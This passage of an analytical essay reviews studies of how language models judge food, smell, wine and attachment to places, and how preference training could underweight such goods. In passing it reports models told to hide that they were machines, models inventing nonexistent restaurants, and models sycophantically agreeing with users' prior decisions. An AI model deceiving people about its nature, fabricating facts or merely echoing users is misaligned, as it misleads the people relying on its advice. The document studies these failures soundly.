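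These tasks differ in many ways, so the comparison is rough, but it makes sense that models would do better here. A person ordering from a menu responds to words, and a text-trained model has access to the same words. Raters who compare two answers about soup also respond to words. A reward model could therefore predict its raters' choices well and still be poor at predicting whether people will like the soup when they taste it.

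The models also chose meat recipes over vegetarian ones more often than people's ratings justified, so they were more likely to get a pair wrong when the vegetarian recipe had the higher rating.

Reports from people who had eaten the food made the models much more useful. When Thomas and colleagues gave o1-preview a tasting panel's scores and comments on a plant-based product and asked how to improve it, food scientists judged its proposals at least as good as their colleagues'. They estimated that working with the model would save them 45% of their time, compared with 22% for working with another food scientist. Nobody then cooked the improved products, so these findings are only opinions about the proposals. But they fit Harman's advice that people who lack an experience should ask those who have had it.

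### A menu with lower emissions

In their most relevant experiment, Thomas and colleagues asked models to revise a 36-dish menu of popular British takeaway food, about half of it vegetarian, for American omnivores. The changes had to cut emissions from the dishes diners chose by at least 75% while keeping the diners just as satisfied. They could not worsen cost, nutrition, preparation time or the number of animals killed, and apart from a few vegetarian staples, the models could use only ingredients already on the menu.

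Two of the models failed to produce a valid menu. The others' menus were entirely vegetarian or vegan. About 50 people chose a dish from o1-preview's menu and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10. Other groups of about 50 saw the original menu or an alternative.

| Menu | Emissions of chosen dishes (kg CO₂e per kg) | Satisfaction | Orders without meat or fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.9 | 8.40 | 20% |
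| Original without beef | 21.7 | 7.74 | 24% |
| Vegetarian dishes from the original | 19.9 | 6.82 | 100% |
| o1-preview alone | 9.6 | 6.51 | 100% |
| o1-preview with an optimiser | 8.7 | 8.44 | 54% |
| The same, with plain ingredient lists for the new dishes | 11.1 | 7.48 | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an optimiser | 10.2 | 7.30 | 38% |

On its own, o1-preview met the emissions target, but satisfaction fell by almost two points. The model may have given taste too little weight. The prompt set a numerical target for emissions but not for satisfaction, and removing all the meat is the surest way to meet it. The model seems unlikely to have underestimated how much people like meat, because in the recipe test the models had, if anything, overestimated this preference.

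The model may also have been unable to do the calculation. The emissions of a mixed menu depend on what people order. Suppose the beef dish produces 60 kg of emissions per kg of food and everything else produces 5 kg. A 75% cut allows an average of about 11.2 kg, so the beef can stay only if no more than about 11% of diners order it. To keep the beef, a model has to predict how popular all 36 dishes will be and add up their emissions, which it can avoid by making the menu vegetarian.

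The optimiser was meant to separate these skills. A model first invented 20 new vegetarian or vegan dishes, which joined the original 36. It then rated all 56 from 1 to 10 for how much American omnivores would like them. A standard optimisation program chose 36 dishes to maximise

total predicted liking + λ × variety

where λ sets how much variety counts. The program also had to keep expected emissions at or below 25% of the original figure and could not increase the number of animals killed. With o1-preview's dishes and ratings, satisfaction returned to 8.44, and after adjusting for differences between the groups of diners the researchers put the cut in emissions at 79%.

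They take this as evidence that the models understood people's preferences but struggled with optimisation. That is plausible, but the experiment supports it less strongly than the headline result suggests. The researchers told the program to maximise liking, so the result can't show how much weight the model itself would have given to taste.

o1-preview's ratings were also not accurate enough to explain why its menu was popular. Given two dishes, they correctly predicted which one people would order more often only 56% of the time, and 50% of the time even when the difference in orders was largest. Claude's ratings were right 73% of the time, yet diners rated its menu only 7.30.

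People rated o1-preview's new dishes without eating them, and the writing probably accounted for part of their satisfaction. When the researchers replaced the model's descriptions with plain lists of ingredients, satisfaction fell from 8.44 to 7.48.

A simpler test would show the model two finished menus, state the emissions and the diners' satisfaction for each, and ask which it recommends. The model would then not have to predict satisfaction or do any arithmetic. If both menus met the emissions target and the model still chose the one diners disliked, the problem would be how little weight it gives to diners' satisfaction.

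### Smell

Marjieh and colleagues' sensory tests of GPT models did not include smell. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) tests it with 1,010 questions in eight tasks. Models are asked, for example, whether a molecule has a smell, which word describes it best and which human smell receptors it activates. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 64.4%. The paper compares the models' scores with chance and with specialised models trained on smell data. It has no scores from people taking the same test, although the answer key draws on people's earlier ratings and descriptions.

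One task gave models the names of two molecules and asked which one people find more pleasant. It used 175 pairs whose average ratings differed by at least 10 points out of 100. All 21 model configurations scored between 70.3% and 74.9%. Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked last on all tasks combined, got 72.0%. Text evidently contains some information about which smells people enjoy, but larger or newer models seem to have extracted little more of it.

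The way a question identified a molecule mattered more. The models scored about 7 points higher on average with common names than with a chemical notation that spells out the structure. Makri and colleagues conclude that models rely mostly on associations between words. Those associations may be enough for vanilla, which people often write about.

Real smells are usually mixtures, and the models did badly on those. They had to rate how similar two mixtures of two to ten molecules smell on a four-point scale, and the best score was 35%. The models seem to have relied on counting shared molecules. For similar-smelling mixtures, accuracy was about 85% when the two had many molecules in common, but close to zero when they had few.

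The models did better at naming a food from a list of the compounds it gives off. Three of them identified 80% of 30 foods and drinks, such as popcorn, coffee and prawns, when given four options for each. The task seems to require mostly information about which compounds chemists have found in a food, which a model could have without representing how the food smells.

In *SNIFF AI* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), forty volunteers sniffed scents and described them aloud. A computer transcribed each description and used an OpenAI embedding model to find the closest match among 20 scents. Makri and colleagues report a success rate of 27.5%. A single random guess would be right 5% of the time.

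The system favoured lemon and peppermint and kept missing rosemary. When one volunteer described a fresh, green plant that people use in stew or with chicken, the system chose eucalyptus. Many cooks would have guessed rosemary, but the system's entry for rosemary gave the plant's Latin name and a chemical registry number and included nothing about stew, chicken or how it smells. The failure may therefore be due more to the system's entries than to limits on what a language model could learn from text.

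### Wine, and photographs of food

People have written a great deal about wine, so it should suit a text-trained model. *SommBench* (Brach, Bedej and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on three wine tasks. GPT-5 answered 97% of multiple-choice questions about wine theory correctly. The models did worse at filling in missing facts about a wine, such as its region, sweetness or body, and none exceeded 65% in any of eight languages. They did worst at judging whether a particular wine goes with a particular recipe.

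The researchers scored the pairings with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 0.39. It accepted 59% of the good pairings and rejected 79% of the bad ones, for 69% correct overall. GPT-5 scored 0.17 despite its near-perfect theory score, and Grok 4, with 96% on theory, scored 0.01. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from low to high, its theory score rose from 80% to 85%, but its pairing score fell from 0.20 to 0.11.

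Many of the models approved bad pairings too often. GPT-4o mini approved 90% of the good pairings and 82% of the bad ones. Brach and colleagues suggest that wine shops and food blogs publish far more recommendations than warnings, and that preference training may reward agreeable answers. Either explanation could be true, and the experiment can't separate them.

The low scores could also reflect differences in taste, because one sommelier judged all the pairings and the researchers say that certified professionals routinely disagree about them. Without a second sommelier's score on the same questions, nobody knows whether 0.39 is poor. A human expert with slightly different taste might score about the same.

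*FoodSense* (Ishraq, Aarushi and colleagues, 2026) has a much better measure of human disagreement. Its 8,382 participants rated the likely taste, smell, texture and sound of food in 2,987 photographs from "very bad" to "very good", with about 22 people rating each photograph. These ratings are closer to liking than similarity is, but they measure expectations, since nobody ate the food. The average ratings for taste and texture correlated at 0.93, so people were probably rating how appetising the picture looked more than four separate sensations.

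The researchers compared five open models with one they had trained on the ratings. Across the four senses, the correlation between a model's predictions and people's average ratings was at most 0.246 for the five open models and 0.372 for the trained one.

Those figures look low, but one person would not do much better. The reliability of a single person's taste rating was 0.169, and that of the average of about 21 people was 0.813. From these we can estimate how well one person's rating would correlate with the average of 21 others:

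√(0.169 × 0.813) ≈ 0.37

For taste, the trained model's correlation was 0.398 and the best untrained model's was 0.328. As with the plant-based foods, the best system roughly matched one ordinary person. The untrained models are fairly small and date from 2025 or earlier, so current leading models may do better.

Some of the untrained models had a fault that a correlation doesn't fully show. InternVL2.5, for example, rated nearly everything delicious. On a scale from 1 to 5, its taste ratings had a mean of 4.49 and a standard deviation of 0.08, while people's average ratings had a mean of 3.88 and a standard deviation of 0.50.

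This would matter in a value model, because only differences between scores affect its choices. Suppose a model adds a taste score like InternVL's to scores for health and price. Two dishes that people rate a full point apart on taste might typically get taste scores only about a sixth of a point apart. Taste would then have little influence on the choice, even if the developers had given it the right weight and the model described every dish with enthusiasm.

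### Taste against health and price

None of these studies compares how models and people trade taste against health or price. The menu experiment comes closest, but its tradeoff is between taste and emissions, and its result has more than one explanation.

In the earlier tasting study by Thomas and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly predicted which of two plant-based meats people would be more willing to buy in only 29% of 82 pairs. Guessing would very rarely do that badly, so the model was probably relying on something that pointed the wrong way. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were also right less than 40% of the time about overall satisfaction. More fat and salt predicted satisfaction fairly well, so these models may have tended to choose the healthier product. The researchers didn't test this, and something else in the ingredient lists might explain the errors.

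Even perfect predictions of taste would not rule out underweighting. Suppose a stew costs £9 and people rate its taste 8 out of 10, while an equally healthy salad costs £7 and rates 6. If people's choices fit the score

0.6 × taste − 0.3 × price

then they will pay up to £2 for an extra point of taste. The stew scores 0.6 higher, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 65% of them will choose it. A value model with the same taste ratings but a weight of 0.15 on taste would pay only 50p for that point. It would score the salad 0.3 higher and recommend it.

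To estimate the two weights, researchers would have to vary taste, health and price separately and give people and the model the same choices. The people should eat and pay for the meals they choose, since the menu experiment suggests that good descriptions alone can raise satisfaction by almost a point.

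## Can language models represent attachment to a particular place or past?

A model can learn from a panel's average rating of a plant-based nugget because the whole panel can taste it, but only one family has lived in the 82-year-old woman's house since 1971. A model that advises her has to rely on what people have written about homes in general, whatever exists online about her town, and what she tells it. Researchers have tested models' knowledge of towns and neighbourhoods in some detail but have done much less on attachment. No published test seems to measure how much weight models give attachment when someone asks whether to move.

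### Passing as a local

In *A Turing Test for "Localness"*, Gao, Cranshaw and Thebault-Spieker (2025) adapted Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell from a written conversation whether the other party is a person or a machine. They recruited 230 people from one county in the American Midwest, of whom 119 considered themselves local and 111 did not. In each text chat, one participant (the decider) had to work out whether the partner was local to the decider's city. The partner was another participant in 85 chats and a language model (Llama 2 70B, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus) in 60.

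All the partners, local or not, had instructions to pass as locals. The models also had to hide that they were machines, and the system delayed their replies to imitate human typing. The chats totaled 932 rounds of question and answer. The table shows how often deciders judged their partner to be local.

| Partner | Local deciders | Nonlocal deciders | All deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local person | 22 of 27 | 15 of 17 | 37 of 44 (84%) |
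| Nonlocal person | 10 of 18 | 20 of 23 | 30 of 41 (73%) |
| Language model | 14 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 25 of 60 (42%) |

The models passed much less often than people did. Among local deciders, the difference between models and local people was statistically significant, but the difference between models and nonlocal people was not. For nonlocal deciders, the paper reports no significant differences, with a p-value of 6.168, which is impossible because a p-value can't exceed 1. Running the same test on the published counts gives 0.00006168, so the paper seems to have left out the exponent and missed one of its clearest results.

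The nonlocal people had lived in the area for more than four years on average, so they had plenty of experience of the city to draw on.

When participants defined localness, they mentioned belonging, relationships and taking part in the community more than twice as often as knowledge of the place. In the chats, however, they asked mostly about knowledge, especially where to eat and what to do. This may be because deciders can check a closing time more easily than a claim to feel at home. One model wrote that it was going to the farmers' market at 12:30, half an hour before it closed. Another suggested an activity by the lake that no local would attempt in that day's rain. Other models named only well-known businesses, not the "hidden gems" that deciders expected a local to know.

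Deciders also noticed a lack of feeling. Their explanations mentioned emotion about three times as often when they had judged a model nonlocal as when they had judged it local. But some of their cues were poor. One decider grew suspicious because a model's answers contained so much knowledge, then reasoned that a machine wouldn't write both "Midwesterner" and "Mid-West".

The deciders judged whether the partner was local, then whether it was human. They correctly identified 46 of the 60 models as machines, so at least 11 must have called the same partner a local and then a machine. Perhaps they thought a machine could be local if it knew enough, or perhaps the second question changed their minds about the first.

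The experiment tests whether a model can pass as someone who belongs, not whether it gives belonging due weight in advice. A model that learned the market's hours and invented a convincing childhood by the lake could still tell the woman to leave her house for a slightly better shower, while one that got the hours wrong could give her good advice. The models had no place of their own to miss, so any attachment they expressed was made up, and some of what the deciders detected was unconvincing role-play. All three models date from 2023 or early 2024, and a current assistant with web search would probably get the market's hours right.

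### What LocalBench measures

*LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) turns the framework from the chat experiment into a test of 14,782 questions about 526 American counties. It has three domains: physical (living in a place and moving around it), cognitive (knowledge of its history, customs and geography) and relational (emotional ties and community life).

The researchers took 6,120 of the questions from the census and other official statistics, 4,000 from local Reddit forums and 4,662 from local news. One question asks for a county's median household income. Another might ask which consulting firm a city hired to review its zoning. They tested 13 models, some with web search. They counted a numerical answer as correct if it was within 2% of the true figure.

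| Model | Non-numerical questions | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 56.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with web search | 35.6% | 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 27.3% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.9% | 3.1% |

Web search helped less than the paper's abstract suggests. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 4.3 points from search. The abstract reports a gain of 13.6 points for Gemini, but that is the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. GPT-4.1 lost 11.4 points on the non-numerical questions when it could search. It also began declining to answer about 7% of them, which can explain only part of the loss.

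The low numerical scores are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. One question asks what percentage of a county's cropland farmers fertilised in 2022, and someone who has lived there for fifty-five years would probably get it wrong too. Gao and colleagues didn't test residents, so nobody knows what a good human score would be.

The bigger problem, for the question of attachment, is what the relational domain contains. Its "emotional connection" category has 838 questions, and 720 of them come from four statistics:

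- the number of residents who report "American" ancestry
- the percentage who are Hispanic or Latino
- an index of ethnic and linguistic diversity
- the percentage with no component of social vulnerability

None of these measures emotion. The researchers told the model that wrote the questions from Reddit and the news to avoid asking how people felt. That rule makes sense for a test in which every question needs one correct answer, but it excludes most of what we would want to know about attachment. The physical domain includes the median year in which a county's homeowners moved in, but a model can state that figure without representing why they stayed.

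### Places with thin records

A model can learn about a place from text only if somebody has written about it. Gao and colleagues' paper on localness cites earlier research that found much less user-generated content about poorer and non-urban areas. LocalBench covers rural, suburban and urban counties but doesn't report separate scores for them, so it can't show how much having less text about a place hurts a model's performance.

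In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) asked five models for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. Each request asked for ten restaurants and described one of 320 invented users, who varied in age, income, sex and whether they lived nearby. On average, 31.1% of the restaurants the models named matched no real local business.

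Newer models invented a smaller share of their restaurants. The share fell from 35.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to 24.3% for the newer GPT-6 Luna, and from 31.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 23.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Web search significantly reduced GPT-6 Luna's share in only two of the five cities.

Even the newer models left about 90% of the real restaurants within five kilometres unmentioned, whichever user was asking. A dense district can have thousands of restaurants, and no adviser should recommend them all, so which ones the models leave out matters more than how many.

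Models invented more restaurants in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors, fewer Yelp reviews and fewer graduates. But with those characteristics held constant, they also invented more in higher-income neighbourhoods. Chen and colleagues suggest that affluent areas may have more small, private places that residents know but nobody reviews. The study supports the idea that models are less accurate about places with less written about them, but not a simple rule that they are less accurate about poorer places. It also can't show whether newer models have narrowed the gap between rural and urban areas.

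The researchers then gave each model a list of 100 real venues in each neighbourhood and told it to pick ten. The models almost stopped inventing venues, but on average a model never picked 41.5% of the listed venues for any of the 320 users. All five models ignored the same 18.8% of venues, compared with the 2.0% expected if their omissions were independent. A venue's number of Yelp reviews predicted whether a model would pick it much better than its rating did.

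Chen and colleagues conclude that models overlook places even when they have the information. That goes a little too far, because the list gave only names and addresses. Those details alone give a model no particular reason to recommend a café, so the information that matters may still be missing.

The models recommended chains, the standardised restaurants that Relph would call placeless, less often than people actually visit them, and independent restaurants more often. In a simulation where 10% of dining decisions followed the models' advice, the average McDonald's lost about $42,000 a year and the average independent restaurant gained about $14,000. The models seem to favour distinctive places, provided that enough people have written about them. A café where the woman has met the same friends every Thursday since 1990 might be distinctive only to her and her friends.

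Better records would help a model get the café's opening hours right, but would help much less with what the café means to her. That meaning probably depends more on the particular pairing of person and place than on the place itself, as it did for Williams and Vaske's students. A model could have detailed information about every street in the country and still be unable to predict who would grieve on leaving which one.

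### What people write when asked

The missing part has to come from the people themselves, and some evidence suggests they can supply it. In June 2021, Tenbrink and Willcock asked 1,071 people in the UK to describe their local area and what it meant to them (*Place attachment and perception of climate change as a threat*, 2023). Respondents also rated how rural the area was and how much climate change threatened it.

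The researchers graded attachment by counting words from four lists. "Quiet", "park" and "village" were weak indicators, "nice" and "leafy" were medium, "home", "lovely" and "memories" were relatively strong, and "love" and "sanctuary" were very strong. The score was

weak × 1 + medium × 2 + relatively strong × 3 + very strong × 4

where each term is the number of words from that list.

Suppose an estate agent writes, "Quiet, leafy street, close to the park, with lovely views." By these lists the sentence scores 11, with one point each for "quiet", "close" and "park", two for "leafy", and three each for "lovely" and "views". If the woman writes, "I planted the pear tree the year we came, and my husband died in the back bedroom," her sentence scores 1, for "tree".

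Tenbrink and Willcock acknowledge that people can express attachment without using any of the listed words. They preferred counting these words because other researchers can check and repeat the count, whereas judging each answer by hand depends on the reader's intuition.

People in the most rural places had the highest scores, as the researchers expected. Longer answers also scored higher, by about 0.15 points per extra word. Rurality and answer length together accounted for about 24% of the variation in scores. Some of the effect of length may be real, since people with strong feelings may have more to say, but some people are talkative regardless of how strongly they feel.

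The researchers also expected people attached to their area to see climate change as a greater threat to it. The attachment score did not predict this, and the most rural respondents saw less threat than everyone else. This doesn't prove the score is a bad measure of attachment, because someone can love a village without expecting climate change to harm it. But the survey included no established attachment questionnaire to compare the score with, so there is also little evidence that it is a good measure.

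But about three-quarters of the respondents used at least one of the listed words when answering a single question on a survey website. Even if Tuan is right that people can never make their feelings about home fully explicit, they can make them partly explicit when asked. A language model can also process the woman's whole sentence and would probably detect more attachment in it than in the estate agent's.

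### Nostalgia and advice about moving

Models can recognise some expressions of attachment to the past. *Memory Is All You Need* (2025) tested how well they identify nostalgic passages. It scored them with F1, which combines the share of a model's "nostalgic" labels that are correct with the share of nostalgic passages it finds, and equals 1 when both are perfect. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o scored 0.673 and a Llama model 0.626. When the models could draw on their own earlier labels, the scores rose to 0.753 and 0.755.

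An assistant may recognise nostalgia in a message but still let it have very little influence on its advice. Researchers would have to examine the advice itself to measure that influence. Two studies of relocation advice come close, but neither measures it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet act as career advisers to an employee considering three cities. The models scored each city out of ten in six languages. They tended to score East Asian cities higher in the local language, such as a Chinese city in Chinese. This doesn't establish a preference for home, because the prompt didn't say where the employee lived or what the employee would leave behind. The researchers chose the cities by economic output and didn't include staying put as an option.

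*Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (Cahyono and Subramanian, 2025) let models advise people to stay. Its 100 questions included 20 about relocation, one of them from someone thinking of fleeing a war. GPT-4o graded five models' answers, including its own, for safety, and all five scored between 98.6% and 100% on relocation. But answers counted as safe for things like asking open questions, offering several perspectives and avoiding orders. An assistant could do all of that without mentioning the home the person would lose.

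Across all 100 topics, 42% of GPT-4o's answers contained no questions, while 61% of those from DeepSeek's model contained six or more. For the woman, such questions could matter more than how much information a model has about her town, since it will have none about the pear tree unless she mentions it. The study counted the questions but didn't record whether any were about attachment.

In a multiple-choice version, the researchers pressed the models to agree with a decision the user had already made. When the user didn't want to act, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek's model moved towards "no" more than 70% of the time. This makes one of the signs of good weighing harder to interpret. If the woman says she can't bear to leave her kitchen and the assistant then advises her to stay, it may have taken the kitchen into account, or it may only be agreeing with her. A test could separate the two by having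 her describe the kitchen without saying whether she wants to stay.

### A street nobody has written about

Suppose the woman's street has 24 houses, has never been in the news and has no businesses to review. An assistant could learn about the street from general text, her own account, or both, but it could not learn everything about it from these sources.

| Source | What the assistant could know |
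|---|---|
| General text | Old terraced houses often have steep stairs. People who leave a home after decades may grieve for years. Neighbours often look out for one another. |
| Her account | The man opposite knocks if her curtains are still closed at nine. She gives pears to six houses every September. She can reach the shop without crossing a road. |
| Neither | Whether the man opposite will still live there in two years. What she relies on but has never noticed. How she would feel after a year in the flat. |

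The assistant can draw on general text to give sensible advice about a typical street, such as suggesting that she think about her neighbours. But it can't learn from that text that one of them checks on her every morning. If she asked it to describe her street, it might make something up, as the models did with restaurants.

Her account takes perhaps a hundred words, and the assistant can combine it with what it has learned from general text. It might point out that the alarm cord in the flat works only if she can reach it, but the man opposite would notice if she couldn't. It might also ask whether any ground-floor home is available on the same street, since she would keep most of what she has described if she moved only six doors away.

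The assistant cannot fill in the last row, however well it reads. She could ask the man opposite about his plans. A few weeks in the flat might show her some of what she relies on without noticing, such as being able to find a drawer in the dark, but not how she would feel after a year.

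## How could preference training lose these goods?

An assistant can learn about the kitchen of the woman of 82, and about the man opposite, by asking her the right questions. Whether it asks, and how it uses her answers, depends partly on how a reward model scores such conversations. Several steps separate her experience of the kitchen from that score, and a good can be lost at any of them. Researchers have demonstrated several of the ways this can happen, but mostly on other subjects, so it is still an inference that they apply to the goods of homes and meals.

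### What people leave unwritten

People rarely write down what everyone already knows. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call the resulting mismatch between the world and what people write about it *reporting bias*. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes that year and 83 plane crashes, yet plane crashes appeared in the text more than twice as often.

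People write about plane crashes more often than about routine things like breathing or finding a drawer in the dark. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that some knowledge goes unstated because people learn it before they can talk, by moving around in the world. One of their examples is that you can't grab something out of reach.

Such knowledge can still appear indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, when the friend describes reaching for a light switch that wasn't there, a reader can infer that she could find the switch without looking where she used to live. She probably wouldn't have mentioned this while she still lived there.

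A model trained on lopsided text doesn't have to repeat the imbalance. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that early language models judged common but unmentioned events better than the text alone would suggest, though they overestimated very rare ones. Larger models did better still. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects. Books mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, and a small model also answered "green". For 198 objects with one typical colour, counting phrases in books gave the right colour 44% of the time. The largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM were right more than 80% of the time after seeing five examples.

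Other omissions have been harder to overcome. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from captioned pictures. Someone posting a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say how many people are standing behind the field. The researchers estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in a collection of two billion used words such as "left of" to describe something visible in the picture. They tested 32 versions of one open model, and neither a larger model nor more captions improved its spatial reasoning. The title is too sweeping, since the best closed models did much better. OpenAI's o1 answered 98% of the spatial questions correctly, but only 65% of the questions involving negation.

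Kamath and colleagues suggest that colour is easier because it looks similar across objects. Black shoes and a black horse are about the same colour, so a model can combine what it has learned about "black" with what it has learned about horses, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". Nobody has tested the comparison, but attachment to a home may be closer to the second case, because knowing what one person would miss about her kitchen doesn't help much in predicting what her neighbour would miss.

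They also showed that people can supply much of what they usually omit. Given an ordinary captioning instruction, people used negation in 2 of 100 captions and described what came before or after the scene in another 2. When the instructions asked for both, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Asking only for counts and positions increased negation only a little and did not increase descriptions of what came before or after. If the same is true when people write about homes, a developer who asks writers about comfort will get more about comfort but may still get nothing about the pear tree.

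Reporting bias could also make a value model give these goods too much weight. Gordon and Van Durme propose that people report what they value even when it is unsurprising, which is why accounts of a forest fire mention destroyed homes before dead chipmunks. People write about the best meal of their lives and the house they lost, but a widow who moves to a warm flat and is content has much less to write about. Many of the women in Fried's Boston survey reported no lasting grief, but a model that learned from memoirs what moving is like might predict that nearly all of them were heartbroken.

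People may therefore write too little about the everyday ease of a familiar kitchen and too much about the agony of leaving it. An assistant that learned from such text could warn the woman about grief and never ask how she locates the drawers. These errors might partly cancel in a score. But how often people mention something differs from how much weight a model gives it, and no published study seems to have connected the two for homes or food.

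### Comparisons that developers don't collect

A reward model can learn about a good from raters only if they see answers that treat it differently. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its raters express. If two draft replies to the woman both leave out the house, a rater's choice between them cannot show how much the rater thinks the house matters.

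Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that a language model's answers to the same prompt often vary little in the values they express. They showed 15,000 people in five countries everyday prompts and asked them to choose between answers selected to express different values. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, their answers favoured secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average.

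The researchers compare this to offering someone an apple or a banana when they want a mamey, a tropical fruit. The models could produce the missing kind of answer, since coverage of traditional values rose to 60% when the researchers asked for four answers that represented diverse values. This is another case in which models have information they don't use unprompted.

The narrowing of answers is well demonstrated for broad social values. Zhang and colleagues did not test attachment to home, but it is a reasonable guess that answers narrow there too. If an assistant's answers about moving all compare stairs and heating, raters can only choose the best of those comparisons.

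Evidence about which subjects preference data cover is weaker. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) labelled 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, by the main human value in each. They classified 37% as information seeking, 31% as wisdom or knowledge, and only 6% as well-being and peace. But none of their seven categories covers taste or place. A question about how to make a grandmother's soup would presumably count as information seeking, so we can't tell from the audit how often such questions come up.

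Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find how paired answers differ, then estimated how each difference was related to raters' choices, after adjusting for length. The table gives some results for Community Alignment, the preference dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected using deliberately varied answers. The last column shows how an answer's odds of being chosen change when a feature increases by one standard deviation.

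| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gives concrete, practical suggestions | 0.39 | +48% |
| Leaves out food and cooking | 0.02 | +2% |
| Emphasises outdoor activities in nature | −0.02 | −2% |
| Focuses on personal emotions and empathy | −0.02 | −2% |
| Offers cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | −23% |
| Emphasises environmental sustainability | −0.28 | −24% |

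The tiny coefficient for food is an average over prompts on many subjects, and a remark about food would be irrelevant to most of them, so raters may still care what they eat.

Raters tended to disfavour responses that brought up sustainability. Three-quarters of them placed themselves at the political centre or left, so hostility to environmentalism probably isn't the main explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was often irrelevant to the question. For example, one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event and got a lecture on renting clothes. The raters' choice was sensible, but a reward model could learn from it to penalise sustainability even where it matters.

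A reward model could penalize the paragraph about the pear tree in the same way if it treated the paragraph as reflection offered in place of practical detail. But Draft B keeps the practical details, so the penalty might not apply. The researchers measured associations in raters' choices and did not test whether a reward model extends them to advice about moving.

In HH-RLHF, answers that gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question won about 7 percentage points more often. This is more troubling for the woman, because training on these choices could discourage an assistant from asking her what she would miss. Preferences differ on Reddit, where answers that offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance won about 10 points more often.

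### Choosing before the meal or the move

Even with a well-chosen pair of answers, the rater has only words to judge. Lambert lists as open questions whether a choice between two answers captures the preference that developers want to record, and whether paid raters' choices also hold for the people who use the assistant. When the answers are about a meal or a move, the outcome also comes after the rating, so a rater who prefers draft A never learns how the woman is doing a year later.

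This could distort the score in either direction. A rater might miss how much better one soup would taste, or might overrate a dull soup because its description is charming. Good descriptions probably helped the new dishes on the takeaway menu this way. A direct test would have raters choose between two recipes, cook both and choose again. No published study seems to have run this test for meals, or a comparable one for moves, so the size and direction of the error are conjecture.

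### A café that one resident in ten loves

Even if raters knew exactly how they would feel, pooling their choices could lose a good that matters a great deal to a few of them.

Imagine that a developer asks the residents of a town to choose between two answers. One recommends keeping an old café and the other recommends replacing it with a better-equipped one. One resident in ten has met friends there for decades and values keeping it 13 units above the replacement. The other nine prefer the replacement by 1 unit. The average benefit of keeping the café is

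0.1 × 13 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.4

so average utility favours keeping it. Now suppose that each resident's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The share of choices in favour of keeping the café is

0.1 × σ(13) + 0.9 × σ(−1) ≈ 0.1 × 1.000 + 0.9 × 0.269 ≈ 0.342

A reward model trained on the pooled choices fits that 34% with a score gap of log(0.342 / 0.658), or about −0.65. The model recommends replacing the café, even though it predicts the residents' choices as accurately as any single score could.

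This happens because a choice between two answers reflects how much someone cares only up to a limit. A resident who values the café by 5 units already chooses it more than 99% of the time. If she valued it more, her choices would hardly change, as the table shows. In every row, the other nine in ten residents prefer the replacement by 1 unit.

| Value of the café to the attached tenth | Average benefit of keeping it | Share of choices for keeping it | Learned score gap |
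|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 31.5% | −0.78 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 33.7% | −0.68 |
| 13 | 0.4 | 34.2% | −0.65 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 34.2% | −0.65 |

With an attachment of 13 units, keeping the café gives higher average utility once about 7% of residents are attached to it, but the pooled choices favour keeping it only once about 32% are.

A graded scale would only partly help. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude, with four degrees of preference for each answer. If attached residents gave the café the maximum of 4 and everyone else gave the replacement 1, the average would still favour the replacement by 0.5. The scale would have to go above 9 to reverse the result. Developers also usually discard the degree of preference before they train the reward model, and keep only which answer was preferred.

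### Hidden context

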